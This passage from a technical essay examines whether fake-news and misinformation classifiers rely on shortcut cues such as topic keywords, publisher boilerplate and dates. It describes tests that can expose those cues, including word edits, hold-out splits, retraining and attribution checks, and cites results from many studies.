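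O'Brien noticed the remnant because "this content" kept appearing in the traced phrases. The network classified one Guardian article as real with high confidence. When O'Brien deleted the remnant and left the reporting unchanged, the same network classified the article as fake, again with high confidence. A network retrained on articles without the remnant labelled the article "real", but because of other phrases.

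The accuracy figures did not reveal the problem with the footer. Overall accuracy rose even though the dictionary filter had cut the vocabulary by 75%, and O'Brien attributed the rise to the network concentrating on more meaningful words. When O'Brien then removed the footer, accuracy fell for both classes. Some of the earlier rise may therefore have come from the footer, which would have stood out more once most other words were gone.

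Deleting a phrase and seeing the output change is much stronger evidence than finding the phrase on a list. But O'Brien could run this test only on a cue that somebody had noticed. "This content" is easy to notice because it is plainly not part of a news story, whereas a habit of phrasing shared by all Guardian reporters would look like ordinary English.

### Leaving out every article about Trump

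To test how much the network depended on topics, O'Brien took all articles containing a certain word out of the training set and used them as the test set, doing this in turn for "Trump", "election", "war" and "email". Accuracy fell each time but stayed fairly high, which O'Brien took to mean that the network could find other language patterns when a topic word was missing.

O'Brien and colleagues repeated the test for "Trump" on a cleaner set of 16,400 articles. They trained on the articles without the word and tested on the 4,416 that contained it. Accuracy averaged 87.7% over five training runs with different random starting settings. It averaged 93.5% on 4,000 randomly chosen articles, when training and testing both had the usual mix of topics. The error rate therefore almost doubled, from 6.5% to 12.3%.

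They attribute the gap to overfitting to the dataset's topics and take the remaining 87.7% as evidence that the network detects fake news on new subjects from language alone, but neither conclusion is secure.

The gap is between results on two different sets of articles. Articles about Trump may simply be harder to classify, even for a network trained on plenty of them. One could check this by training on some of the Trump articles, testing on the others and comparing the result with 87.7%, but the paper does not report such a test. The share of fake articles probably also differed between training and testing. In the thesis, O'Brien counted "Trump" 3,664 times in the fake data and 1,926 times in the real data. If the 4,416 test articles had the same proportions, about 66% of them were fake, compared with about 38% of the articles left for training. A network trained mostly on real news will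 miss some fake items for that reason alone. The size of the training set is an unlikely explanation, since both tests left about 12,000 articles for training.

The hold-out test behind the 87.7% figure removed only articles that mentioned Trump from the training set. Other election articles, such as those about Clinton, WikiLeaks or the leaked emails, stayed in, so any related words that survived the cleaning could still serve as cues. The word vectors make this easier, because a network can apply what it has learned about one politician's name to another name with a similar vector. O'Brien accepted in the thesis that the network might have relied on such related words.

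The real articles about Trump also came from the same two newspapers as the real articles in the training set, so a network that had learned those newspapers' house styles would do well on any topic they covered. Preslav Nakov, a fake news researcher at the Qatar Computing Research Institute, raised this problem in MIT News' *Peering under the hood of fake-news detectors* (2019), asking how to prevent such a system from learning that real news has to read like The New York Times or The Guardian. The higher error rate on New York Times articles in O'Brien's thesis suggests that his concern was justified.

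### Forty words instead of whole articles

The MIT researchers started with a classifier and searched for the words it used. Thibault and colleagues instead gave a model only a few words and tested how well it did. They did this for many of the 75 datasets in their survey.

For each dataset, they removed the stop words and took the 40 most frequent remaining words. They then trained a random forest using only these 40 words as input. A random forest combines the predictions of many decision trees, each of which applies a series of simple tests to the input. They measured performance with macro F1, the equally weighted average of the F1 scores for true and false items. Guessing at random in proportion to the labels gives about 50%.

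They could run this check on 26 collections of short claims and eight of longer texts, and they flagged six of each kind. For some datasets they also trained a forest on the date alone, given either as a number of days or as the first three digits of a tweet's ID.

| Flagged dataset | Contents | Macro F1 from 40 words | Macro F1 from the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoAID | COVID-19 news and posts | 60.9% | 48.3% |
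| IFND | Indian news | 82.2% | not tested |
| MM-COVID | COVID-19 claims in six languages | 77.1% | not tested |
| TruthSeeker2023 | Tweets matched to PolitiFact claims | 66.8% | not tested |
| Twitter15 | Rumours on Twitter | 62.2% | 85.6% |
| Twitter16 | Rumours on Twitter | 66.4% | 95.9% |
| BanFakeNews | News articles in Bangla | 91.8% | 98.3% |
| BenjaminPoliticalNews | Political articles | 72.2% | not tested |
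| Celebrity | Celebrity gossip | 64.0% | not tested |
| CT-FAN | Articles from fact-checking sites | 62.2% | not tested |
| ISOT | Reuters and flagged websites | 91.8% | 87.7% |
| TI-CNN | US political news | 89.1% | 78.1% |

TruthSeeker2023 has the clearest topic keywords. Of the tweets that mention Biden, 10,620 are labelled false and 44 true. All 2,584 tweets that mention Harris are labelled false. The tweets that mention Trump are less one-sided, with 6,229 labelled true and 3,651 false. "Pfizer", "vaccines" and "michigan" are consistently associated with the label "false", and "marijuana", "wealth" and "terrorism" with "true". A model trained on this dataset could learn to reject any statement about Harris, even a true one.

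The way the dataset was built probably explains much of this. Its creators took about 1,400 claims that PolitiFact had checked, searched Twitter for tweets with the same keywords and labelled the tweets based on the original claims. The dataset's 180,000 tweets average around 130 per claim, and at that rate some 20 claims would be enough to produce all the tweets about Harris. The labels on tweets about any one politician may therefore depend on PolitiFact's verdicts on only a few dozen statements.

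### Frequent words can carry style

A model that scores highly using only 40 words may be relying on publisher cues rather than topic keywords. In IFND, "fact" appears in 9,367 false items and 17 true ones, and "viral" in 2,812 false items and 59 true ones. Both are publisher cues, because the dataset's true items come from newspapers and its false ones from the fact-checking columns of other outlets, where "fact check" and "viral" are probably standard headline wording. "Court", which appears in 937 true items and 82 false ones, is more likely to be a topic word.

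ISOT shows the same ambiguity. The forest reached 91.8% there, but Verma found that the highest-weighted words in a logistic regression on ISOT included "said", "video", "featured", "getty" and the names of weekdays. These words come from the routines of a news agency on one side and of websites with stock photographs on the other. There were far too many such cues to remove by hand. When Verma deleted the 1,000 highest-weighted words and retrained the model, its F1 was still 0.926.

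Of the eight collections of longer texts, only FA-KES, on the war in Syria, and FakeNewsAMT passed the keyword check. For FakeNewsAMT, crowd workers took genuine news stories and wrote a false version of each, so both classes cover the same subjects. The forest scored 45.7% on it, no better than guessing. The better of the two models in *A Deep Learning Approach for Automatic Detection of Fake News* still reached 83.3% accuracy on FakeNewsAMT, so it must have used something other than the presence of the 40 most frequent words, perhaps the way crowd workers write.

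### When the date alone predicts the label

The date check uses no words, and Thibault and colleagues could apply it to only 19 datasets because most of the others have no dates. In their discussion, they named seven with a problem: Twitter15, Twitter16, BanFakeNews, ISOT and TI-CNN from the table above, plus MediaEval (72.2%) and Rumors (74.2%). In their overview of all datasets, they also marked ClaimsKG, FibVID and X-Fact, which scored about 62%. These three are borderline, since in the discussion they described the datasets outside the seven as reasonably balanced over time.

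A classifier given only an article's text has no date to use, but it can learn the events of each period. Verma counted 2,926 fake articles in ISOT from outside the period that the real articles cover. Any event reported only outside that period therefore appears only in the fake class.

### Claims that nobody could decide from the text

The survey's third check showed that at least half of the claims are undecidable without a search. Annotators judged 1,230 claims and also marked those too vague to decide even with a search. A dataset passed if at least 75% of its claims were decidable with a search, a threshold Thibault and colleagues called generous. Most of the claim datasets failed. Those that passed included FEVER and HoVer, whose claims people wrote based on Wikipedia.

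Even these results may be too favourable. The annotators agreed on about 77% of the claims they shared, and the survey counted a claim as half decidable when two of them disagreed. But if one annotator thinks of two senators a statement could refer to, the statement is ambiguous, even if the other annotator thought of only one.

If a claim's text isn't enough to determine whether it is true, a model given only that text can classify it correctly only by luck or from some cue. High scores on such datasets are therefore suspicious. On IFND, the forest, using 40 words, scored 82.2%, while GPT-4, then a leading language model, scored an F1 of 56.5% even though it could search the web. GPT-4 wasn't trained on IFND, so it couldn't have learned that "viral" signals a false claim in that dataset.

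However, undecidable claims do not fully explain the results. A later version of GPT-4 tended to score better on datasets with more decidable claims (a correlation of 0.56), but the decidability of an individual claim hardly predicted whether the model would be right about it. The check also does not identify the cue behind a high score, which could be topic, publisher or writing style.

### What a dataset permits and what a classifier does

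Training a model on only keywords or dates shows how well they predict the label. A classifier that reads the full text may or may not use the same information. In ISOT, an extreme example, every article has a subject field with a label such as "worldnews", and no label appears in both classes. Verma trained a model on this field alone and got an F1 of 1.000. But a classifier that receives only titles and article text cannot have used the field.

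Keywords are a less clear-cut case, because the full-text classifier does see them. Researchers have studied the same question in language inference, where a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. On SNLI, a large dataset of such pairs, a model that sees only the hypothesis gets about 70% right, which should be impossible if the labels depended on both sentences. Many researchers concluded that models trained on SNLI ignore the premise.

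Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this with examples that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting model had labelled correctly. They rewrote each premise so that the right answer changed. One hypothesis said that a girl was riding her ox in a desert. In the original premise she was walking the ox through a green field, and in the new one she was riding it across the Sahara. A model that relied on the hypothesis would give the old answer. RoBERTa, trained on the full pairs, gave the new answer in 76% to 90% of cases for five of the six possible changes of label. For the sixth, from "leaves it open" to "implies", it did so in only 42%. So the model had mostly learned to use the premise, even though it could have done fairly well on the dataset with the hypothesis alone.

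This result does not always hold. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) found that models trained on full inputs may still rely on the shortcut, depending on the task and the data.

Shortcuts are arguably a bigger problem in news classification than in language inference. In SNLI, the premise contains the information a model needs, so the model can learn the task without shortcuts. For a large share of the claims in the misinformation datasets, the text does not contain the answer, and a model that ignored every shortcut cue would have little to use. Accurate text-only classifiers therefore probably rely on shortcuts of some kind, though not necessarily on names and events.

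A low score from a keyword-only model doesn't prove that a dataset is free of keyword shortcuts either. The forest in the survey used only 40 words, and a surname that appears in 1% of the texts would rarely be among them. Its score can also be hard to interpret. In FakeCovid, about 99% of the items labelled true or false are false, so a model that always predicted "false" would have a macro F1 of about 50%. The forest scored 49.9%, which was low enough for FakeCovid to pass the survey's test.

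*Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) describes a related problem. A BERT model given only the SNLI hypotheses got 70.1% right. Adding one word from the premise raised this to 74.6%, solving about 15% of the examples the model had missed. The extra cue depended on combining that word with the hypothesis, so a test on hypotheses alone could not have found it. In news, a politician's name might be equally common in real and fake articles but indicate "fake" whenever it appears with "emails". A network given the whole article could learn this pattern, but a list that scores each word separately would miss it.

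## Does a listed word change the prediction?

The most direct way to test whether a classifier uses a word is to edit the text and run the model again. O'Brien did this with the Guardian footer, and an analyst can do it with any word on a keyword list. The test also settles cases that error rates cannot. For example, the hypothetical model that used only anonymous sourcing had a high false positive rate on "WikiLeaks" items, but removing the name from those items would not change its output.

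### One news item, edited four ways

In an invented example, an accurate report reads, "Emails published by WikiLeaks show that Senator Hale met a mining lobbyist in March, the senator's office confirmed on Tuesday." A classifier gives it a 0.81 probability of being fake. "WikiLeaks" is on the keyword list. "Hale" is about as common in the training texts but is not on the list, so it can serve as a control. All probabilities in this example are illustrative.

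| Edit | Edited words | P(fake) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | published by WikiLeaks show | 0.81 | |
| Delete the name | published by show | 0.60 | −0.21 |
| Mask it with a neutral token | published by ____ show | 0.55 | −0.26 |
| Mask it with its entity type | published by ORGANISATION show | 0.46 | −0.35 |
| Swap it for another name | published by Greenpeace show | 0.42 | −0.39 |
| Control: delete "Hale" | that Senator met | 0.75 | −0.06 |
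| Control: swap "Hale" | that Senator Brandt met | 0.79 | −0.02 |

Deleting the word leaves a broken sentence. Masking it keeps the sentence's structure, and replacing it with its entity type also preserves the information that an organisation published the emails. Swapping in "Greenpeace" produces normal English, but it introduces whatever the model has learned about Greenpeace.

Deleting the control word "Hale" lowers the probability of "fake" by 0.06, so some of the 0.21 drop from deleting "WikiLeaks" may come from damage to the sentence. Swapping "Hale" has a much smaller effect than deleting it, and the difference between the effects of swapping the two words is 0.37. All four edits of "WikiLeaks" lower the probability, but only the last two take it below 0.5 and change the label to "real".

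These edits test whether the model's output depends on the name when the rest of the text is there. One can also ask how far the name gets on its own. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, use a standard pair of measures for this:

comprehensiveness = P(label | full text) − P(label | text without the chosen words)

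sufficiency = P(label | full text) − P(label | chosen words alone)

Both measures use the model's output for the label it gave the full text. Replacing "WikiLeaks" with the neutral mask lowers that output from 0.81 to 0.55, so comprehensiveness is 0.26. If the model still output 0.74 with every other word masked, sufficiency would be 0.81 − 0.74, or 0.07. Low sufficiency means that the chosen words alone almost reproduce the original output.

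### Flip rate and mean change

A single item proves little, so the analyst edits every test item that contains the word and summarises the results. Flores and Hao (2022), in *An Adversarial Benchmark for Fake News Detection Models*, report two figures:

flip rate = texts whose predicted label changes / texts edited

mean change = (1/n) Σ [P(fake | edited text) − P(fake | original text)]

The flip rate measures the changes a user of the classifier would notice, but it leaves out any change in probability that doesn't cross the cutoff. The mean change includes these, but rises and falls can cancel out. If a swap raises the probability by 0.3 for half the items and lowers it by 0.3 for the other half, the mean change is zero. It therefore helps to average the absolute changes too, and to count flips to "fake" and flips to "real" separately.

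Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell applied a swap test to a toxicity classifier in *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases* (2019). They took 1,000 comments from each of four online sources, replaced a "he" or "she" in each with the names of controversial public figures, and compared the scores. The highest and lowest scores for the same comment differed by about 0.11 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. "I hate Justin Timberlake" scored 0.90, while "I hate Rihanna" scored 0.69.

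They also compared which comments were labelled toxic before and after each replacement. Of the comments labelled toxic before, after or both, between 10% and 40% changed label, depending on the cutoff. Many labels can therefore change even when the average score changes by only a few hundredths. The names had more effect on comments with low toxicity scores, which suggests that a name matters most when the rest of the text gives the model little information.

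### Which words make a fair control?

Almost any edit changes a neural network's output a little, so a flip rate means little by itself. The basic control is to edit the same number of other words, chosen at random, in the same texts and in the same way, and to repeat this many times. If masking the listed words flips the prediction for 12% of texts and none of 100 random choices flips it for more than 4%, the listed words clearly affect predictions more than ordinary words do.

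The random words should match the listed ones in frequency and part of speech. Deleting a verb usually damages a sentence more than deleting an adjective, and a rare name may affect a model differently from a common one. In a classifier trained on news from the 2016 election, Flores and Hao found the most extreme attributions for words that appeared in few documents, such as the names "Sanford" and "Jody", which occurred only once or twice. Attributions for "Trump", "Hillary" and "Obama" averaged close to zero. If listed names were compared with common words like "the" or "people", differences caused by frequency or part of speech could be mistaken for an effect of being on the list.

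A second kind of control changes something that should not matter. *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026) examines language models that decide whether two records describe the same thing. On one dataset, hiding the names scored 60.6% to 68.8% on an index of changed verdicts in six of nine combinations of model and prompt, and 18.4% to 48.0% in the other three. No other edit, including shuffling the order of the information, scored above 7%. The task is not news classification, but the same comparison would suit tests of news classifiers because it rules out unstable verdicts as the explanation.

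The choice of new name can also affect the result of a swap. *Automatic Detection of Entity-Manipulated Text using Factual Knowledge* (2022) compares three ways to replace a name in a news article with another of the same type: choosing at random from the 5,000 most frequent names, choosing at random from the 5,000 least frequent, or using the language model GPT-2 to generate a name that fits the context. For the investment firm Relay Ventures in an article about devices, a random choice might be Salesforce, while GPT-2 generated Samsung. Frequent names are likely to have their own associations in the training data, and rare ones may be unfamiliar to the model. An analyst who swaps "WikiLeaks" for only one other name can't tell which of the two names caused the change. Averaging over 20 or more replacements largely avoids this problem.

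### Unnatural text

A common objection to deleting or masking words is that this produces text unlike anything in the training data. If the prediction then changes, the cause may be the unusual text rather than the missing word.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) showed how large this effect can be for images in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their network classified 76.68% of unaltered test photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of each image with a uniform value, accuracy fell to 0.5%. A new network trained on images with the same kind of damage reached 63.53%. The damaged images therefore still contained most of the information needed for the task, but the first network had not learned to classify images like these.

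Hase and colleagues give the example of a BERT model trained to label single words as positive or negative. Masking the word leaves only the mask token, an input the model was never trained on. Its output then depends largely on the random numbers from which training started, so it is very little evidence of what the model learned from its data. Removing one name from a news article is a much smaller change, but the classifier may still never have encountered the mask token while training on the news labels.

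Their remedy is to add a heavily masked copy of every training text, with the same label, so that the model also learns from masked text. This lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points on average over six datasets. But it requires access to the training process, and the test results then apply to the new model, so it can't be used to examine a finished classifier. For that, swaps are usually the better choice because the edited text still reads like news, and random controls can show how much of a deletion's effect comes from damage to the text.

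### Cues that stand in for each other

A change in output after a well-controlled edit is good evidence that the model uses the word. An unchanged output is weaker evidence that the model doesn't use it, because other words in the text may carry the same information.

Suppose that in a logistic regression "WikiLeaks" and "leaked" each add 2 to the sum z, and the rest of the article adds zero. With both words, z is 4 and the probability of "fake" is 0.98. Removing either word alone lowers z to 2 and the probability to 0.88, so the prediction is still "fake". Removing both lowers the probability to 0.50. Testing the words one at a time therefore shows two changes of 0.10, although removing them together changes the probability by 0.48. This is partly because the probability scale is compressed near 0 and 1. Comparing z before and after the edit avoids this compression, if the model outputs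 z or the analyst can calculate it from the probability.

In neural networks, the second word may contribute nothing until the first is removed. When that happens, even z doesn't show the effect of removing one word at a time. The practical solution is to edit related words together, such as all the names from one affair, or a name and every phrase that refers to the same person.

### Retraining answers a different question

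All the tests so far edit the input of a fixed model, so they test what that particular model uses. The other design removes the words from both the training and test texts and trains a new model. Hooker and colleagues proposed this method, called ROAR ("remove and retrain"), so that the model would be tested on data edited in the same way as its training data.

A model retrained without the listed words can learn other cues to replace them. O'Brien tested the Guardian footer with both the original network and a retrained one. The original network depended on the footer, but the retrained one classified the same article correctly without it.

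Verma's ISOT model kept a high score when retrained without its 1,000 highest-weighted words, but the original model may have depended heavily on those words. If retraining without certain words lowers accuracy more than retraining without random ones, those words very likely carried information that the rest of the text could not fully replace.

Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, adapted the method to text and addressed the problem of redundant words. Their example is the film review "The movie is great. I really liked it." A method that ranks words by importance may put "great" first and "liked" far down, since either word is enough for the model to predict the sentiment. If only "great" is masked, "liked" still gives the sentiment away, and the retrained model does just as well. They therefore rank the words, mask the top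 tenth, retrain, and rank the remaining words again with the new model. "Liked" should then rise to the top and be masked in the next round. On medical records about diabetes, which contain many repetitions, only the repeated ranking showed that one of the tested methods was finding important words.

Applied to a keyword list, this procedure would show how many layers of substitutes a dataset contains. It takes a lot of computation because every round requires new training, and it still doesn't show what the first model used.

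### Models given only the names, or everything else

One can take this design to its limit by training one model on the names alone and another on the text without them.

In *Is Less Really More?*, Cao, Nguyen and Zafarani (2025) trained XLNet, a neural network similar to BERT, on different parts of the articles in two collections, ReCOVery and Fake_And_Real_News. Named entities make up less than 9% of the text in ReCOVery.

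| Input | ReCOVery | Fake_And_Real_News |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | 95.55% | 97.60% |
| Named entities only | 86.82% | 90.08% |
| Title only | 82.25% | 85.21% |
| Author only | 76.99% | not tested |

Always choosing the larger class would give about 65% accuracy on the ReCOVery test set and 52% on the other. A classifier can therefore predict most of the labels from a list of names that contains no claims. The names may reveal more than the topic, however, because news agencies and websites also count as entities, and their names may identify the publisher.

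As with the 40-word models, a high score does not prove that the full-text model uses the same words. Cao and colleagues also trained XLNet on adjectives and adverbs alone, and it reached about 94% of its full-text accuracy, slightly more than when it was trained on names.

On ReCOVery, the full-text model scores almost nine points higher than the names-only model. If the names-only model learned about as much from the names as possible, the full-text model must be using something besides names for some articles. The test set has only 184 articles, so the gap amounts to about 16 of them.

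In *Enhancing Disinformation Detection with Explainable AI and Named Entity Replacement*, González Silot, Martínez Cámara and colleagues (2025) started with a network related to RoBERTa that classified COVID-19 tweets with a macro F1 of 98.41%. When they removed web addresses, hashtags, user names and emoticons and retrained it, the score fell to 97.80%. Attributions showed that "Rwanda", "Tanzania", "Netflix" and "Nicaragua" still strongly influenced its predictions, so they replaced every name with its type, such as "person" or "location", and retrained it again. The score fell to 96.34%.

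On this dataset, a model retrained without specific names scores about one and a half points lower. Names may have contributed more than that to the original model, since the retrained one may have found substitutes. The retrained model can also still use topic keywords such as "vaccine" and "lockdown", which are not names, and the type labels still show that a tweet mentions, say, three places and no people.

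González Silot and colleagues also tested the models on other collections of COVID-19 tweets, where most scores rose after the changes. One model's macro F1 rose from 26.10% to 66.31%. A score of 26% is far worse than guessing, so at least one cue the model used before the changes must have pointed to the wrong label in the new data. But the researchers removed names, hashtags and web addresses all at once, so any of them could have been that cue.

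The analyst can learn more from name-free text by running the original full-text model on it without retraining, and also on a version of the text with an equal number of other words masked. This test measures how much the original model depends on names.

### When an edit changes the truth

Swapping names can also change whether a report is true. In the invented item, WikiLeaks published the emails and Greenpeace did not, so the swap makes a true report false. A classifier that checked the claim should move towards "fake". An unchanged prediction is therefore not always a good result, since a classifier that ignored names would give the same output for both versions and be wrong about one of them. Prabhakaran and colleagues make the same point about sentiment scores, which should differ between "he is like Hitler" and "he is like Gandhi".

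The illustrative model's score moved from 0.81 to 0.42, towards "real", when the report became false. A learned link between "WikiLeaks" and "fake" would explain a shift in that direction, but knowledge of who published the emails would not.

Another solution is to use edits whose effect on a claim's truth is known in advance. Replacing "WikiLeaks" with "the website founded by Julian Assange" does not change the claim, so a model that evaluates claims should give nearly the same output. The 2026 study *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks* includes a useful check for such edits.

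In that study, people and a language model checked whether articles rewritten in a different tone kept the central facts of the originals. Of 22 fake articles that the classifier had caught, 10 were labeled "real" after a neutral rewrite, while only 5 of 45 correctly classified real articles changed to "fake". Since the facts had mostly stayed the same, the classifier must have relied partly on tone.

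Flores and Hao built their benchmark from three kinds of edits, each with a known correct label. The first adds or removes "not", as in "the source of hacked emails is not Russia", so the label should flip. The second replaces a Democrat's name with a Republican's or the reverse. For this edit, they selected by hand only real statements that the swap would make untrue, so the prediction should become "fake". The third deletes adverbs such as "totally" and "absolutely" from fake statements, which should stay "fake".

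A BERT model trained on LIAR, a collection of short political statements, was right 57.5% of the time when deciding between "fake" and "real". Another, trained on news from the 2016 election (the Kaggle Fake-News dataset), was right 98.8% of the time.

| Edit | Correct response | Flip rate, LIAR | Flip rate, Kaggle | Mean change, LIAR | Mean change, Kaggle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | Label flips | 15.5% | 0.3% | +0.021 | −0.0001 |
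| Party swap | Becomes "fake" | 20.0% | 4.0% | +0.052 | +0.014 |
| Adverbs removed | Stays "fake" | 0.0% | 0.9% | +0.027 | −0.008 |

The Kaggle model had almost perfect accuracy, and negating a statement hardly changed its predictions. This agrees with Schuster and colleagues' finding for Grover, although the negation script used here was crude and could miss sentences. The LIAR model's predictions seem to change more, but with an accuracy of 57.5%, many of its probabilities were probably close to the cutoff, where any edit can flip the prediction. A random-word control is impossible for the negation test, but replacing names with others from the same party would have been a good control for the party swap.

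Flores and Hao conclude that the models lack knowledge of the facts, but the same results are weaker evidence that the models rely on topic keywords. If the Kaggle model had depended heavily on individual politicians' names, changing the name should have flipped more than 4% of its labels. It may have relied on other cues, or on several names at once. The adverb result is also some evidence against O'Brien's view that exaggerated language was an important sign of fake news in 2016, but it comes from a different model and dataset, and other emotional words remained in the text.

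Newer detectors still miss most edits of this kind. *Decoupling Consistency and Conflict across MLLM Layers for Fake News Detection* (2026) tests models that compare a news photograph with its text. It changed one phrase at a time in descriptions of 100 photographs from real news items, producing 400 false versions. A standard fine-tuned model classified 74 of these as fake, and the paper's new method classified 169 (42.25%) as fake. Wrong objects and scenes were easier to detect than wrong events and claims.

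### Do attributions find the words a model uses?

Editing every word in every article takes a long time, so many analysts look at attributions first. This works only if the attributions are faithful to what the model computes, and different methods can disagree. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) found that one method ranked "eastwood" as the most important word in a film review, two ranked it lowest and a fourth put it in the middle.

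To find out which methods to trust, they planted shortcuts by adding artificial words to copies of film reviews and online comments and setting the labels according to those words. In the simplest version, one word determined the label. In one of the two harder versions, the label depended on whether two words appeared together, and in the other it depended on their order. The altered copies enlarged each training set by 20%.

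They then checked that the models had learned the shortcuts. On test texts where only the planted words predicted the label, the models got at least 99.7% right, while models trained on the original data got 50%. The models therefore relied on the planted words, and a faithful method should rank those words at the top. The table gives the share of top-ranked words that were planted, as a range over nine combinations of dataset and shortcut. The LSTM is an older type of network that reads a text word by word.

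| Attribution method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient size: how strongly the output reacts to a small change in the word's vector | 0.87–1.00 | 0.37–1.00 |
| Gradient × input: the gradient multiplied by the vector itself | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–1.00 |
| Integrated gradients: gradients averaged on the way from a masked text to the real one | 0.47–0.99 | 0.71–1.00 |
| LIME: a simple linear model fitted to the outputs for 3,000 copies with random words masked | 0.59–1.00 | 0.66–1.00 |

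No method was best for both networks, and small choices in how a method was calculated affected the results. For example, averaging the gradient's components instead of taking their overall size reduced the scores for BERT to between 0.34 and 0.46. Madsen and colleagues also found that no method was consistently better than the others in their masking and retraining test on eight datasets.

Flores and Hao's evidence on news comes from applying gradient × input to a BERT model, the combination that did worst in the table. Their finding that rare names have the most extreme attributions may be right, but it needs to be checked by editing the text.

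The planted words of Bastings and colleagues were artificial and always determined the label, which makes them easier to find than a real name. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) used actors' names, which are closer to topic keywords. They put the names into film reviews so that one appeared only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones, and trained GPT-2 to classify the reviews. The names were in 0.3% of the training reviews. Replacing the original actor's name with the "negative" one in positive test reviews cut accuracy from 84.09% to 54.30%, and the reverse swap in negative reviews cut it from 69.91% to 33.43%. At a frequency of 1%, the model misclassified every review with a misleading name. A name can evidently decide the prediction even when it is too rare to be among a dataset's 40 most frequent words.

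Eshuijs and colleagues then compared how well attributions separated the planted names from random names of the same length and gender. LIME did better than integrated gradients. Their own method, which traces the output back through the parts of the network that react to the names, did about as well as LIME or better and needed one run of the model per text instead of 3,000. *Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (2024) also reports an encouraging result for SHAP, the method González Silot and colleagues used. In a BERT model, SHAP gave planted words larger values than other words, and the values shrank as the planted association became weaker.

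In all these experiments, the researchers knew which words to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied the case where nobody knows what to look for in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They worked with images, for example X-rays of hands in which only the youngest children's X-rays had a hospital tag. To check whether a model used the tag, they added it to other X-rays and counted how often the prediction switched to the youngest group. They classed a model as reliant on the tag if this happened in more than 85% of cases and as normal if it happened in fewer than 10%. The same test would work for news. One could insert "WikiLeaks" into items that the model classifies as real and count how many predictions change to "fake".

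When the tag was in the image, attributions for the reliant models highlighted it. On a scale where 1 means a perfect match with the tag, four methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81 on the hand X-rays. But they also scored between 0.46 and 0.61 for normal models, which did not use the tag. An analyst who already suspects "WikiLeaks" could therefore see it highlighted in a model that does not use it, and only editing the word would reveal the mistake. On X-rays without the tag, the attributions gave little sign of a problem with the reliant models.

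Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a classifier of dog breeds. Participants who did not know about the planted signals did not reliably reject the flawed models, whichever explanations they received. Among those who had been warned, only people given a method that tests named concepts, rather than attributions, rejected them. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some explanation methods may detect an unknown signal, and proposes a way to compare methods in that situation.

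## Does accuracy hold on topics and events left out of training?

Unlike editing individual words, a hold-out test doesn't require the analyst to suspect particular words in advance. The analyst leaves every text on a chosen topic or event out of training, then tests the model on those texts. If the model depends on words tied to the training topics, its accuracy should fall because those words won't help it classify texts on a new topic.

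How far accuracy falls depends on what the split between training and test data separates. The usual random split separates only individual texts, so the same events, names and websites appear in both sets.

| Split | What stays out of training | Cues that can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Only the test texts themselves | Topics, events, publishers, near copies |
| Topic | All texts on a subject | Publishers, writing style, related names |
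| Event | All texts on one happening | Publishers, people involved in several events |
| Publisher | All texts from certain sites | Topics, events, agency reports that many sites reprint |
| Dataset | A whole second collection | Publishers and articles that both collections contain |

The usual weakness of a topic split is that words related to the held-out topic remain in the training texts, as they did in the "Trump" hold-out by O'Brien and colleagues. A stricter split would remove every training text that contains any name or event term connected with the topic.

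Splitting by topic or event also leaves publishers' house styles as a cue. Splitting by publisher removes that cue, but it requires several publishers in each class, and in ISOT every real article comes from Reuters. Few collections are large and well documented enough for researchers to vary topic, publisher and date separately. Verhoeven and colleagues built the misinfo-general benchmark for this purpose.

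Accuracy can also fall because the test texts are harder, there is less training data, or the ratio of true to false articles has changed. The cleanest test is therefore to train two models on the same number of texts, one with the topic included and one without it, and test both on the same articles.

### Tweets about the same event

*Probing Spurious Correlations in Popular Event-Based Rumor Detection Benchmarks* (Wu and Hooi, 2022) compares random and event splits on three rumour datasets, Twitter15, Twitter16 and PHEME. Each tweet is labelled true, false, unverified or not a rumour, so random guessing is right about 25% of the time.

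To build Twitter15 and Twitter16, the collectors took a fact-checked claim, searched Twitter for its keywords and gave the tweets they found the claim's label. Twitter15 has 1,490 tweets from 298 events. The largest event, the death of the actor Paul Walker, has 80 tweets, all labelled "true", and 78 of them contain his name. The method also mislabelled some tweets, including one that linked to an authentic Reuters photograph connected with the airliner MH17. It is labelled "false" because it shares keywords with a claim about a fabricated picture.

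A random split spreads each event's tweets across the training and test sets. Wu and Hooi set aside 10% of the tweets for validation (choosing between versions of a model) and divided the rest three to one between training and testing, so 67.5% went into training. If a test tweet comes from an event with five tweets, each of the other four has roughly a 67.5% chance of being in the training set, and the chance that none of them is there is 0.325⁴, or about 1%. A model can therefore label nearly every such tweet correctly by matching the event's keywords to the label they had in training.

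In the event split, no event appears in both training and testing. The table gives the range of accuracies for eight existing models, averaged over 20 runs. Four are language models such as BERT, and the other four also use how a tweet spread. The last column is for Wu and Hooi's own method.

| Dataset | Random split | Event split | Event split, with the publisher's other tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
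| Twitter15 | 74.0–89.2% | 30.5–42.8% | 61.8% |
| Twitter16 | 72.7–90.2% | 28.8–44.3% | 64.9% |
| PHEME | 58.3–69.2% | 37.3–43.4% | 46.3% |

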